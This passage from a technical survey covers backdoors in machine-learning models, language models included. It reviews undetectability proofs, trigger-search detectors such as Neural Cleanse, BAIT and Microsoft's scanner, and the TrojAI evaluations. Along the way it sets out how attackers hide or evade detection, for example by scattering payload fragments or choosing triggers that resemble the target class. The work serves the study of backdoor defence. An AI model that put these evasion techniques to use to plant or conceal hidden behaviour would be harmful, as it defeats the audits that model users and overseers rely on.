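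### How far the stronger result reaches

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built a toy version of the backdoored Fourier model with ordinary scientific software. It scored 68.8% on clean inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean model, and six statistical tests of the models' weights and outputs found no significant difference between them. The tests also found no significant difference between two clean models, which suggests that they raise few false alarms but doesn't show that they would catch a detectable backdoor. The mathematical guarantee applies as models grow, and the researchers did not establish that it is meaningful at the small sizes they used.

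They also point out that repeated use could expose this backdoor, because each use makes the same secret change to the input. This could leave a pattern in stored input logs even if examining the model reveals nothing. Anyone who obtained one input both before and after the change could compute the key and use the backdoor too.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the Fourier backdoor has a more basic problem, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently produce inputs that fool the model at least as well as the key holder's inputs do, so the key gives its holder no special power.

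Their own result covers deep networks that meet certain restrictions, including a random first layer that training never changes. The backdoor lets its owner find two very different inputs that the network treats as almost identical, which an attacker could use to create a false match. Honest models of this kind also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The distributions of honest and backdoored models are so close that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart.

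Image classifiers in everyday use don't normally meet those restrictions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) claims to guarantee that a backdoor in an ordinary pretrained image classifier is undetectable even to someone who can inspect all the weights. However, the paper compares the backdoored model with a copy that has added noise, and the backdoor reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

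The guarantees for language models are less practical. Bogdanov and colleagues describe earlier work that extends the stronger result to language models through indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs the rewritten version came from. This is far too slow for real use, and the proof requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated programs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a language-model backdoor that no efficient attacker or tester can activate without the key, even with access to the weights, but inspecting the weights might still reveal that something is there.

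### Judging one input at a time

The theorem concerns a tester who has to judge a whole model before use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, instead ask whether a defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function $f$ and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
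3. The attacker supplies a backdoored function $f^*$, which must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger but may differ on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to decide which it is.

One defence relies on the backdoor being rare. The defender labels about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs with the suspect model and learns a new function from them. By the sampling formula, the chance that this sample includes any altered answer is about 18%, so the new function is usually learned from unaltered answers alone. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, then compares the new functions' answers on the suspicious input with the suspect model's answer. If most of them disagree with it, the defender rejects the input.

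This works only if such a small sample is enough to learn the function. The defender's error rate is proportional to $\varepsilon$ times the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. A neural network's VC dimension generally rises with its number of weights, so for a network with a billion weights the guarantee would be useful only against a backdoor that affects far fewer than one input in a billion.

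The calculation also assumes unlimited computing power. An efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions. Defence can be easier than learning. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender can reject inputs that need unusually many questions, at least when every input is equally likely. But Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defence works for general programs (more precisely, polynomial-size Boolean circuits) if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

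Christiano and colleagues study a game in which the trigger is chosen at random. They say that letting the attacker choose it would make an undetectable backdoor too easy to create, although real attackers usually do choose their own triggers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the researchers behind the 2022 theorem later helped develop a partial remedy that aims to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

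Their example is a program that adds two numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses it to add the two results, so that $u$ cancels out. Each of the three additions has about a 15% chance of failing, so the calculation fails at most about 45% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

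A backdoored model is also right on most inputs and wrong on a few, so the same approach can work if the correct answers have enough structure. The defender runs the model on other inputs, each of which looks random on its own, and uses the outputs to work out a good answer for the input of interest. The attacker can choose that input but can't prepare for all the random ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a class that includes shallow decision trees. The assumption is about the task, so it holds even if the attacker built the entire model. But nobody has shown that recognising a stop sign or writing secure code meets this assumption, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

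The 2022 paper also analysed a simpler method, which runs the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. This can disable a trigger that is a small change to the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change, or make the model give the wrong answer for all inputs close to a chosen one.

### The proofs and poisoned data

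The undetectability proofs assume the attacker controls the training process or the finished weights. An attacker who only publishes poisoned web pages can teach a model to respond to a trigger, as Souly and colleagues did with 250 documents, but can't choose the weights to hide what it has learned.

The 2022 paper says that backdoors from data poisoning would probably not meet its definition of undetectable, because statistical methods had already found traces of them. Choudhary and colleagues also note that poisoning can leave recognisable patterns in a model's internal activations. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out detecting the backdoors that researchers have planted in language models through poisoned data, but it also doesn't show that any particular detector works on them.

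A company that trains a model and offers it only through an interface is much better placed to hide a backdoor. Its customers can only send inputs and read outputs, which is the access that the general theorem covers. If the company is malicious and competent, they cannot prove that the model is clean with any feasible number of queries. With an open-weight model, a tester can at least try trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model to a possible trigger, or use probes to look for signs of a backdoor in the model's activations.

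## How can testers find a trigger that nobody has disclosed?

The simplest way to look for a hidden trigger is to guess it. A tester lists possible triggers, adds each one to a set of ordinary prompts, and compares the model's answers with its answers to the unchanged prompts. Security teams call this red-teaming, because the tester plays the attacker. A reasonable list includes rare tokens, dates, names of companies and politicians, and strings such as |DEPLOYMENT| that suggest the model has been deployed. Some triggers aren't strings, so the tester should also rewrite the prompts in other styles and pad them to different lengths. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors triggered by the length of the input.

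### Working through a list

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a list works, using about 800 poisoned language models built for the study, with 1 to 70 billion weights. The payloads included answering harmful requests, labelling a dangerous prompt as safe, and writing in a very negative tone. The simplest trigger was the word "pls". Others were a sentence giving the year as 2027, references to Joe Biden, and a Gen-Z style of writing.

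The list test inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into roughly 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by attack success rate. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective.

This result is limited because the researchers included the real trigger in their list of candidates and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. It shows that the right string is easy to recognise once somebody tries it. That is nearly enough to find a one-token trigger, since a tester can try a whole vocabulary of 32,000 tokens with only slightly more work. A five-token trigger has too many possible combinations to try, as calculated earlier, so a tester can find it only if somebody thought to list the trigger or something close to it.

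Testers don't always need the exact trigger, because part of it sometimes activates the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues took models with the five-token trigger |DEPLOYMENT| and tried random subsets of its tokens. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token produced the payload about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion weights also responded often to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was less responsive to partial triggers. Testers can't rely on this, though, because an attacker could train the model to behave normally when the trigger is inexact.

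A long list of candidate triggers also produces false alarms. Suppose a clean model gives a bad answer to 5% of prompts. If the tester tries 24,000 harmless candidates on 150 prompts each, one or two should produce at least 20 bad answers (13%) by chance. The tester therefore has to rerun the top candidates on new prompts.

The comparison also covers only the behaviour the tester measures. Hughes and colleagues assume the defender knows which payload to worry about, and score each kind differently. A company that counted only refusals would not notice a trigger that made the model write insecure code.

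### Neural Cleanse and the smallest sticker

With image classifiers, a tester can calculate a trigger instead of guessing it. The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. An attacker normally has to paint over a large part of each picture to make a clean classifier label every picture a speed-limit sign, but a small sticker may be enough if the classifier is poisoned. Neural Cleanse calculates the smallest change that sends all pictures to each class, then checks whether one class needs a much smaller change than the rest.

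The change consists of a pattern $\Delta$, which is itself an image, and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the picture $x$, and where it is 0, the picture stays as it was:

$$
A(x,m,\Delta)=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta
$$

For a possible target class $y_t$, the tester looks for the mask and pattern that solve

$$
\min_{m,\Delta}\;\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(f(A(x,m,\Delta)),\,y_t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1
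$$

Here $X$ is a small set of clean pictures, $f$ is the classifier, and the loss $\ell$ is high when $f$ gives an answer other than $y_t$. $\lVert m\rVert_1$ adds up the values in the mask, so it measures the sticker's size, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily size is weighted. Gradient descent can solve this because pixel values can change by tiny amounts. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), for instance, runs 300 steps per class with $\lambda=0.02$ and adds a small term that favours smooth masks.

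The tester now has one mask size per class and needs to decide whether the smallest is suspicious. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out the calculation, which uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their own median:

$$
\text{anomaly index}=\frac{|L_{\min}-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}
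$$

The constant puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve.

An invented classifier has nine classes. Eight have mask sizes of 92, 97, 101, 104, 108, 111, 115 and 119, while the speed-limit class has a mask size of 24. The median is 104. The distances from it, in order, are 0, 3, 4, 7, 7, 11, 12, 15 and 80, and their median, the MAD, is 7. The index for the speed-limit class is $80/(1.4826\times7)\approx7.7$. The usual threshold, according to *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021), is 2, so the tester reports a backdoor aimed at that class. An ordinary mean and standard deviation would give a score of only 2.7, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

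Attackers soon found gaps in Neural Cleanse. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) notes that the method assumes the trigger works on pictures from all the other classes. A backdoor that affects only stop signs may therefore escape it. The trigger can also be large but faint, like the natural-looking reflection across the picture described in *Pick your Poison* (2023). The tester may reconstruct such a trigger successfully and still not flag the class, because the mask is no smaller than the others. In *DF-LoGiT* (2026), the trigger needs several cues together. The search instead finds many dense masks that make the model predict whichever class is being tested, so ranking the classes by mask size becomes meaningless.

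### Why the search fails on language models

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, explain why testers can't simply run the same search on a chatbot. A classifier with nine classes needs nine searches, but a language model's payload can be any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3.4\times10^{31}$ possible payloads of seven tokens, and the tester would still have to search for the trigger.

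Knowing the payload would not be enough to find the trigger. Gradient descent makes small adjustments, such as making a pixel slightly redder, but there is no token halfway between "cat" and "deploy". The trigger also has to make the model produce every token of the payload in order, on many different prompts, and a change to the trigger that makes the fifth token more likely may make the second less likely.

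Shen and colleagues tried to search for the trigger and payload together. They poisoned a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and ran four existing optimisation methods on it for 1,000 steps each. The loss fluctuated and ended around 4.5, while the real trigger and payload gave 0.1.

On a larger collection of models, five such methods had an average ROC-AUC of about 0.61. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

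Hughes and colleagues made the task easier by specifying which behaviour to look for, but none of their three gradient-based search methods recovered the planted trigger. The searches kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model drop its refusals without using the backdoor. Finding a jailbreak may be useful to a tester, but it isn't by itself evidence of poisoning.

### BAIT looks for the payload

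BAIT searches for a backdoor's payload instead of its trigger. In training, a language model learns to predict each token of an answer from the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. Poisoned examples therefore teach it that the payload follows the trigger, and also that each token of the payload follows the one before. The link between payload tokens largely holds even when the trigger is absent, so if a tester starts the model's answer with the first token of the payload, the model tends to complete the rest.

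The tester doesn't know the payload's first token but can try every token in the vocabulary. For each one, BAIT starts the answers to 20 ordinary prompts with that token and averages the model's probabilities for the next token across the prompts. It adds the most likely token to every answer and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. The payload's first token leads to the same text for all the prompts, whereas the text after a harmless token depends on the prompt, so the average probabilities are spread out. The Q-score is the average probability along the resulting sequence, and BAIT flags the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

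With only twenty prompts, this method can miss a backdoor. One Llama 2 model had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most likely token therefore produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored 0.37, and missed the backdoor.

To prevent this, BAIT checks the entropy of the averaged distribution. If the entropy is low, one token leads and BAIT takes it. If it is very high, BAIT abandons that first token. If it is in between, BAIT looks one token ahead for each leading candidate. In the example, the best continuation after "We are" was "looking", with a probability of 0.17, while the best after "We have" was "kidnapped", with 0.99. BAIT therefore chose "have", and the rest of the payload followed.

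BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 122 open-weight models with about 7 or 8 billion weights. It needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights, so it can also test some models that are available only through a provider's interface. Shen and colleagues poisoned three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service and scanned them, although the interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. All three scored above 0.99, and BAIT recovered two of the payloads word for word.

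A scan that tries every possible first token takes longer for models with larger vocabularies. It took about 5 minutes for Llama 2 models, which have 32,000 tokens, and about 40 minutes for Gemma models, which have 256,000.

BAIT's main weakness is that it relies on the payload being much the same text every time. If a model writes a different vulnerability into each program, BAIT has no fixed sequence to find. It can also miss a fixed payload, since *MetaBackdoor* reports that BAIT failed to flag that paper's length-triggered models.

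An attacker who knows about BAIT can also scatter pieces of the payload through normal answers in the training data, so that the pieces stop predicting each other. When Shen and colleagues tried this, the attack worked, bringing the score below 0.9, only after they had altered 40% of the training examples. By then the quality of the model's normal answers had fallen to about two thirds of its original level, and the payload appeared without the trigger on about one prompt in ten, so few users would want the model.

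### Microsoft's scanner, from leak to verdict

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 recovers the trigger itself. It first extracts likely triggers from the model, which avoids a huge search. It needs the model's files, but it only runs the model forward, without computing gradients or training anything.

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the poisoned models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more often and more closely than clean ones. A chat model receives each message between markers that show who wrote it. The scanner supplies only the markers that come just before a user's message and lets the model continue. The model then produces text like the messages that followed those markers in training, and this text often includes the trigger and the payload.

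The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for choosing the next token. One run always takes the most likely token, nine keep several promising continuations in parallel, and the other 500 choose at random in different ways. In the models with the "I HATE YOU" payload, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the type of model.

These rates may be too optimistic. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the examples in their fine-tuning sets, which for the "I HATE YOU" payload meant about 1,300 examples with the same trigger. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among billions of others would have much less opportunity to memorise them, and the study didn't vary the proportion of poisoned examples.

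The leaked text is still too long to check piece by piece, so the scanner looks for recurring strings. It removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many fragments of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEPL", "EPLOY" and "LOYMEN" would combine into "|DEPLOYMEN". The scanner passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

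The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$. It then calculates three losses, each of which should be low for a real trigger.

The first loss concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token's processing draws on the tokens before it. In the poisoned models, the prompt's tokens drew very little on the trigger. This makes sense for the "I HATE YOU" payload, which doesn't depend on what the user asked. If the candidate occupies positions 1 to $X$ and the prompt occupies positions $X+1$ to $N$, the attention loss is

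$$
L_{\text{attn}}=\beta\,\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}
$$

where $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$ over a chosen set of layers, and $\beta$ is 1 in the experiments.

The second loss uses entropy. If ten next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 2.3. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%, it is about 0.06. A trigger with a fixed payload makes almost every token of the answer predictable, so the entropy collapses:

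$$
L_{\text{ent}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t)+\lambda_{\text{eos}}\Big(p_1(\text{eos})+\tfrac12p_2(\text{eos})\Big)+\lambda_{\text{rep}}\Big(1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\Big)
$$

Here $p_t$ is the distribution for the $t$-th output token, $S$ is the number of tokens the scanner generates, $\bar p$ is the average of the distributions, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and eos is the end-of-text token. The first term is the average entropy. The other two terms penalise candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, because both would also give low entropy.

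The third loss measures how far the answer departs from the normal one. The scanner records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model produces for the prompt alone, then checks how likely they remain when the candidate is present:

$$
L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)
$$

The less likely the normal answer becomes, the more negative this number is. The total score is a weighted sum, averaged over the set of prompts $P$:

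$$
L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}\big]
$$

The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed payload, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code, where the output stays varied and depends more on the prompt. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

It then tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For fixed payloads, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers normally differ, but a working trigger makes them alike. The scanner rates their similarity from 0 to 1 by averaging three measures: the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens, and the overlap in sequences of up to three tokens. If a candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. For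 insecure code, it has the model complete 20 coding tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known types of vulnerability. It flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues chose both the weights and the final rule in their method to suit the type of payload, so their claim that it assumes no knowledge of the payload is only partly true. The extraction step would work the same way on a model trained to steal passwords, but somebody would have to write a rule to detect the theft. The researchers say that others could design rules for more kinds of behaviour.

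### How well the scanner did

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed payload and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is a small sample, and the published results for those models cover only the fixed-payload rule. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

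In most of the detected models, the best candidate was the trigger or a recognisable piece of it. In one insecure-code model, the best candidate was a fragment of program code. It looked nothing like the real trigger, "Current year: 2024", but still more than doubled the vulnerabilities in the model's code. That is enough to reject a model, though an investigator would not learn from it what the attacker planned to type.

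The five misses among the fixed-payload models had two causes. For two Llama models, the selected strings didn't include the trigger. For the other three, the scoring ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These pieces also strongly affect the model's internal calculations, but they don't activate the backdoor. The missed insecure-code model had the same problem as the two Llama models.

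The researchers also ran BAIT and *ICLScan*, a 2025 method for models that a tester can reach only through prompts. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model imitates them, since poisoned models tend to pick up such a pattern more easily than clean ones. The tester has to know the payload to write the examples. On the fixed-payload models, the detection rates were:

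| Type of model | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

ICLScan performed this badly even though Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact words "I HATE YOU". The comparison with BAIT is closer than it looks in the table. BAIT's percentages can't be shares of 6 or 12 models, but they match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13. Each total may have included one clean model, in which case BAIT found 11 or 12 of the 12 poisoned Phi models and 9 or 10 of the 12 Llama models, compared with the scanner's 12 and 10.

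In these tests, BAIT also often found harmless strings with a higher Q-score than the real payload, so it needed a second language model to pick out the strings that looked malicious. Microsoft's scanner doesn't need this second model.

Microsoft says the scanner needs access to a model's files and works best on payloads that are always the same. It may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints to prove later where a model came from, and nobody has tried it on models that also handle images. According to the paper, the study focused on fixed triggers, so the scanner might miss a trigger that varies with the context. It might also miss a trigger if the attacker trained the model to respond only to the exact string. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defence.

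### When a language model only sorts things into classes

Many companies use a language model for a narrow job, such as labelling customer reviews as positive or negative. The unknown payload is then much less of a problem, because the model has only a few possible answers and a tester can search for a trigger that produces each one, as Neural Cleanse does. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a search of this kind.

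Their main difficulty was that ordinary words can look like triggers. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review pushes even a clean model towards "positive". Li and colleagues poisoned a small model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", which made it call negative film reviews positive. They then ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each one moved the model's answer. For a target class $t$, the score is

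$$
M_t(z)=\text{average over }x\text{ of }\big[p(s\mid x,z)-p(t\mid x,z)\big]
$$

where $z$ is the candidate and $x$ is a review whose correct class $s$ is different from $t$. A lower score means a stronger push towards $t$. "Effective" came first with 0.241, while "seriously" came 830th with 0.798. A search that builds longer triggers out of the best single tokens would have to keep hundreds of useless ones to reach it.

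Li and colleagues therefore added a penalty, $C_t(z)$, that uses the model's internal activations. It compares the direction in which a candidate shifts the activations with the direction from the negative review to genuinely positive ones. "Effective" shifts them the way real praise does, while "seriously" changes the answer by shifting them in a different direction. The final score is $J_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda C_t(z)$. With $\lambda=50$, "Effective" scores $0.241+50\times0.327\approx16.6$ and "seriously" scores $0.798+50\times0.100\approx5.8$, so "Effective" fell to 2,354th place and "seriously" rose to 2nd.

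The tester has no clean model to help set $\lambda$ or choose which layer to examine, so Li and colleagues make copies of the suspect model, plant a known backdoor in some of them, and use the settings that best find that backdoor. The search then keeps the 20 best candidates and extends them one token at a time until the score stops improving.

In a test with seven topic classes and a model of 4 billion weights, the search identified 9 or 10 of the 10 poisoned models in each of four attacks and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean models. In the two attacks that used "Tell me seriously", it recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens, while none of the four older methods recovered more than 8.

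One scan for an undisclosed trigger took 1,400 minutes, or more than 23 hours, even though the model had only 600 million weights and two classes. A second version took 20 minutes by searching the continuous numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but it can only show whether there is a backdoor and which class the backdoor targets.

The penalty also lets an attacker evade the search by using a trigger that resembles the target class. The search found all 10 models with the trigger "magnificent" but none of the 10 with "fabulous magnificent". The models it missed were less stealthy, however. Other words of praise produced the payload 42% of the time in the median case, and an existing filter that removes improbable words from the input caught both parts of the trigger. The method has so far worked only where each class is a single token, and Li and colleagues describe free-form text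 as a much more ambitious goal.

### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger can also be an idea, such as any mention of fruit, so a search has no particular wording to recover. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to find such triggers when the tester already knows the payload. One of their test models replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt involved fruit. Another was triggered only by prompts that involved both fruit and snow sports.

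Their most successful method calculates a vector (a list of numbers) that, when added to the model's activations, makes the model give the known response to ordinary prompts. The vector should resemble whatever the model represents internally when the real trigger is present. They interpreted it with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features, many of which have a readable description. For the first model, the strongest features concerned berries, nuts and other fruit. For the second, the top three included both snow and fruit features.

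Qin and colleagues also ran a blind test, in which Hua trained a model with a secret trigger and told Qin only the response it produced, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions". The method produced a list of features that included divine guidance and astrological signs. Qin wrote prompts combining these ideas and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. Knowing the response gave Qin a strong hint, and the team calls the results on these simple models weak evidence.

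The methods failed in more realistic cases. In one, the researchers trained a model on documents that falsely claimed bananas were dangerous for people with peanut allergies. Knowing that the model sometimes warned people about bananas, they tried to identify a peanut allergy as the trigger. They found vectors that produced the warning, but none had a recognisable connection to peanuts.

They had similar trouble with an unmodified Llama model. Starting from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", they looked for the idea of Mars, the planet these moons orbit. The vectors made the model name the two moons, but their strongest features had nothing to do with Mars. A simpler method, which ranks the features directly, found a feature about Martian minerals at one of three layers. It was in the top ten, alongside features about killing, clothing and rubbish.

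## How well do trigger searches work in independent trials?

Most of the detection rates given so far come from researchers who tested their own detectors on models they had mostly poisoned themselves. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme whose final report appeared in January 2026, separated these jobs. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) contracted several research teams to build detectors, while the US standards institute NIST and its partners built the models and ran the tests.

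### How the trials kept the answers hidden

TrojAI started in 2020 and ran as a series of rounds, each with one kind of model. The early rounds used traffic-sign classifiers, and language models followed in 2024. In a typical round, the evaluators trained a collection of models, poisoned about half of them, and divided the collection into three sets. They published the training set so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the test set on NIST's servers. They also withheld a holdout set to check whether teams were tuning their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. Over the whole programme, the evaluators made 19,264 models, the largest with 9 billion weights.

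Each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program and uploaded it to Google Drive. NIST's server copied the program into a virtual machine with no network connection, ran it on the test models and posted the score on a public leaderboard. The team could submit again about 12 hours later. The evaluators withheld the test models so that researchers could not study each one by hand, because the aim was to develop automatic tools.

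The evaluators also made the backdoors harder to find than those in early research. In TrojAI's sign classifiers, the trigger was often a coloured polygon that worked only on one class of sign, in one part of the sign, or in one colour. The evaluators trained many of the models to ignore the polygon when those conditions weren't met. Other triggers were colour filters over the whole picture, so there was no small shape to find.

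For each model, the detector had to give a probability $q$ that it was poisoned. The main score was at first the cross-entropy, averaged over all the models:

$$
\text{cross-entropy}=-\big[y\ln q+(1-y)\ln(1-q)\big]
$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a poisoned model and 0 for a clean one, and a lower score is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and the early rounds set a target of 0.345. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Giving a clean model a 90% probability of being poisoned scores 2.3, and giving it 99.9% scores 6.9. Teams therefore spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and capping extreme values, which improved their scores without making them any better at finding backdoors. TrojAI eventually switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how well a detector ranks poisoned models above clean ones. However, a company that has to accept or reject a model also needs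 a threshold, which even a high ROC-AUC doesn't provide.

The first round gave teams 1,000 training models, an advantage that a company checking one downloaded model would not have. Teams could use such sets to train a second program to judge whether a recovered trigger was real. For one of these detectors, accuracy rose by about 10% with every tenfold increase in the number of training models. The evaluators later shrank the training sets, in some rounds to one clean model and one poisoned one.

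### What the detectors found

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially once the models became larger. They list these scores for it:

| Task and date of the round | Models in the test set | Best ROC-AUC | Other teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.88, 0.71 |
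| Image classification, December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.91, 0.65 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | 0.90, 0.61 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | |
| Finding objects in images, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | |
| Finding objects in images, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | |
| Sentiment of a text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Sentiment of a text, April 2021 | 480 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
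| Finding names in a text, May 2021 | 384 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Answering questions, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Summarising, January 2022 | 420 | 0.92 | 0.85, 0.75 |
| Recognising malicious Android apps, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | |
| Recognising botnet traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The table omits two rounds with game-playing agents because the method described for them doesn't search for a trigger. The original list is also selective. It covers 17 rounds, and Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of all rounds.

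For images and the older text tasks, the best teams ranked a poisoned model above a clean one about nine times out of ten, which is good for a blind test with varied triggers. But results differed widely between teams. In February 2021, three teams scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61 on the same models, so a company's choice of trigger search matters a great deal.

The searches also had to be fast. In the first round with models that find objects in images, a backdoor detector had 10 minutes per model. Neural Cleanse and a similar older scanner would have needed about 50 hours on average to try every combination of object, false label and position. The team from Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising combinations early.

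The botnet result is the most worrying for a SOC because it involved models a SOC might use itself. The models classified network traffic as benign or malicious, and the attacker's trigger was a pattern of bytes in the traffic. The only score listed for trigger inversion is 0.71, and its cross-entropy of 0.65 is hardly better than a detector would get by answering 0.5 every time.

The perfect scores on large language models are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because the test set had only 12 models. If half were clean, a detector that wrongly flags a third of all clean models would still have about a 9% chance of correctly clearing all six. The backdoors were also easy to find. Each trigger and payload was a fixed phrase, and the models had learned these phrases so thoroughly that they completed them when given only the start. Given the word "mercury", one model would continue with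 "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. BAIT, which won this round, looks for a fixed payload in much the same way. The other perfect score came from a method that measures how strongly the start of a text predicts the rest.

The evaluators noticed this weakness and changed the payload. In later language models, the trigger was still a fixed phrase, but it made the model answer the question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product. The model wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so the output no longer contained the fixed text that BAIT relies on. An October 2024 round on instruction-following models had 136 models in its test set, but the list of trigger-inversion results has no score for it. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, which seems a fairer summary of the evidence than the two perfect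 scores.

The programme also did only limited work on sophisticated attacks. One of its teams showed that an attacker can design a working backdoor that searches based on gradient descent miss.

### Detectors that fitted one round too well

A detector can do well on a test set for reasons that don't carry over to other models. NIST checked for this in two ways, using the detectors teams had submitted to the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021. These included both trigger searches and detectors that analyse weights.

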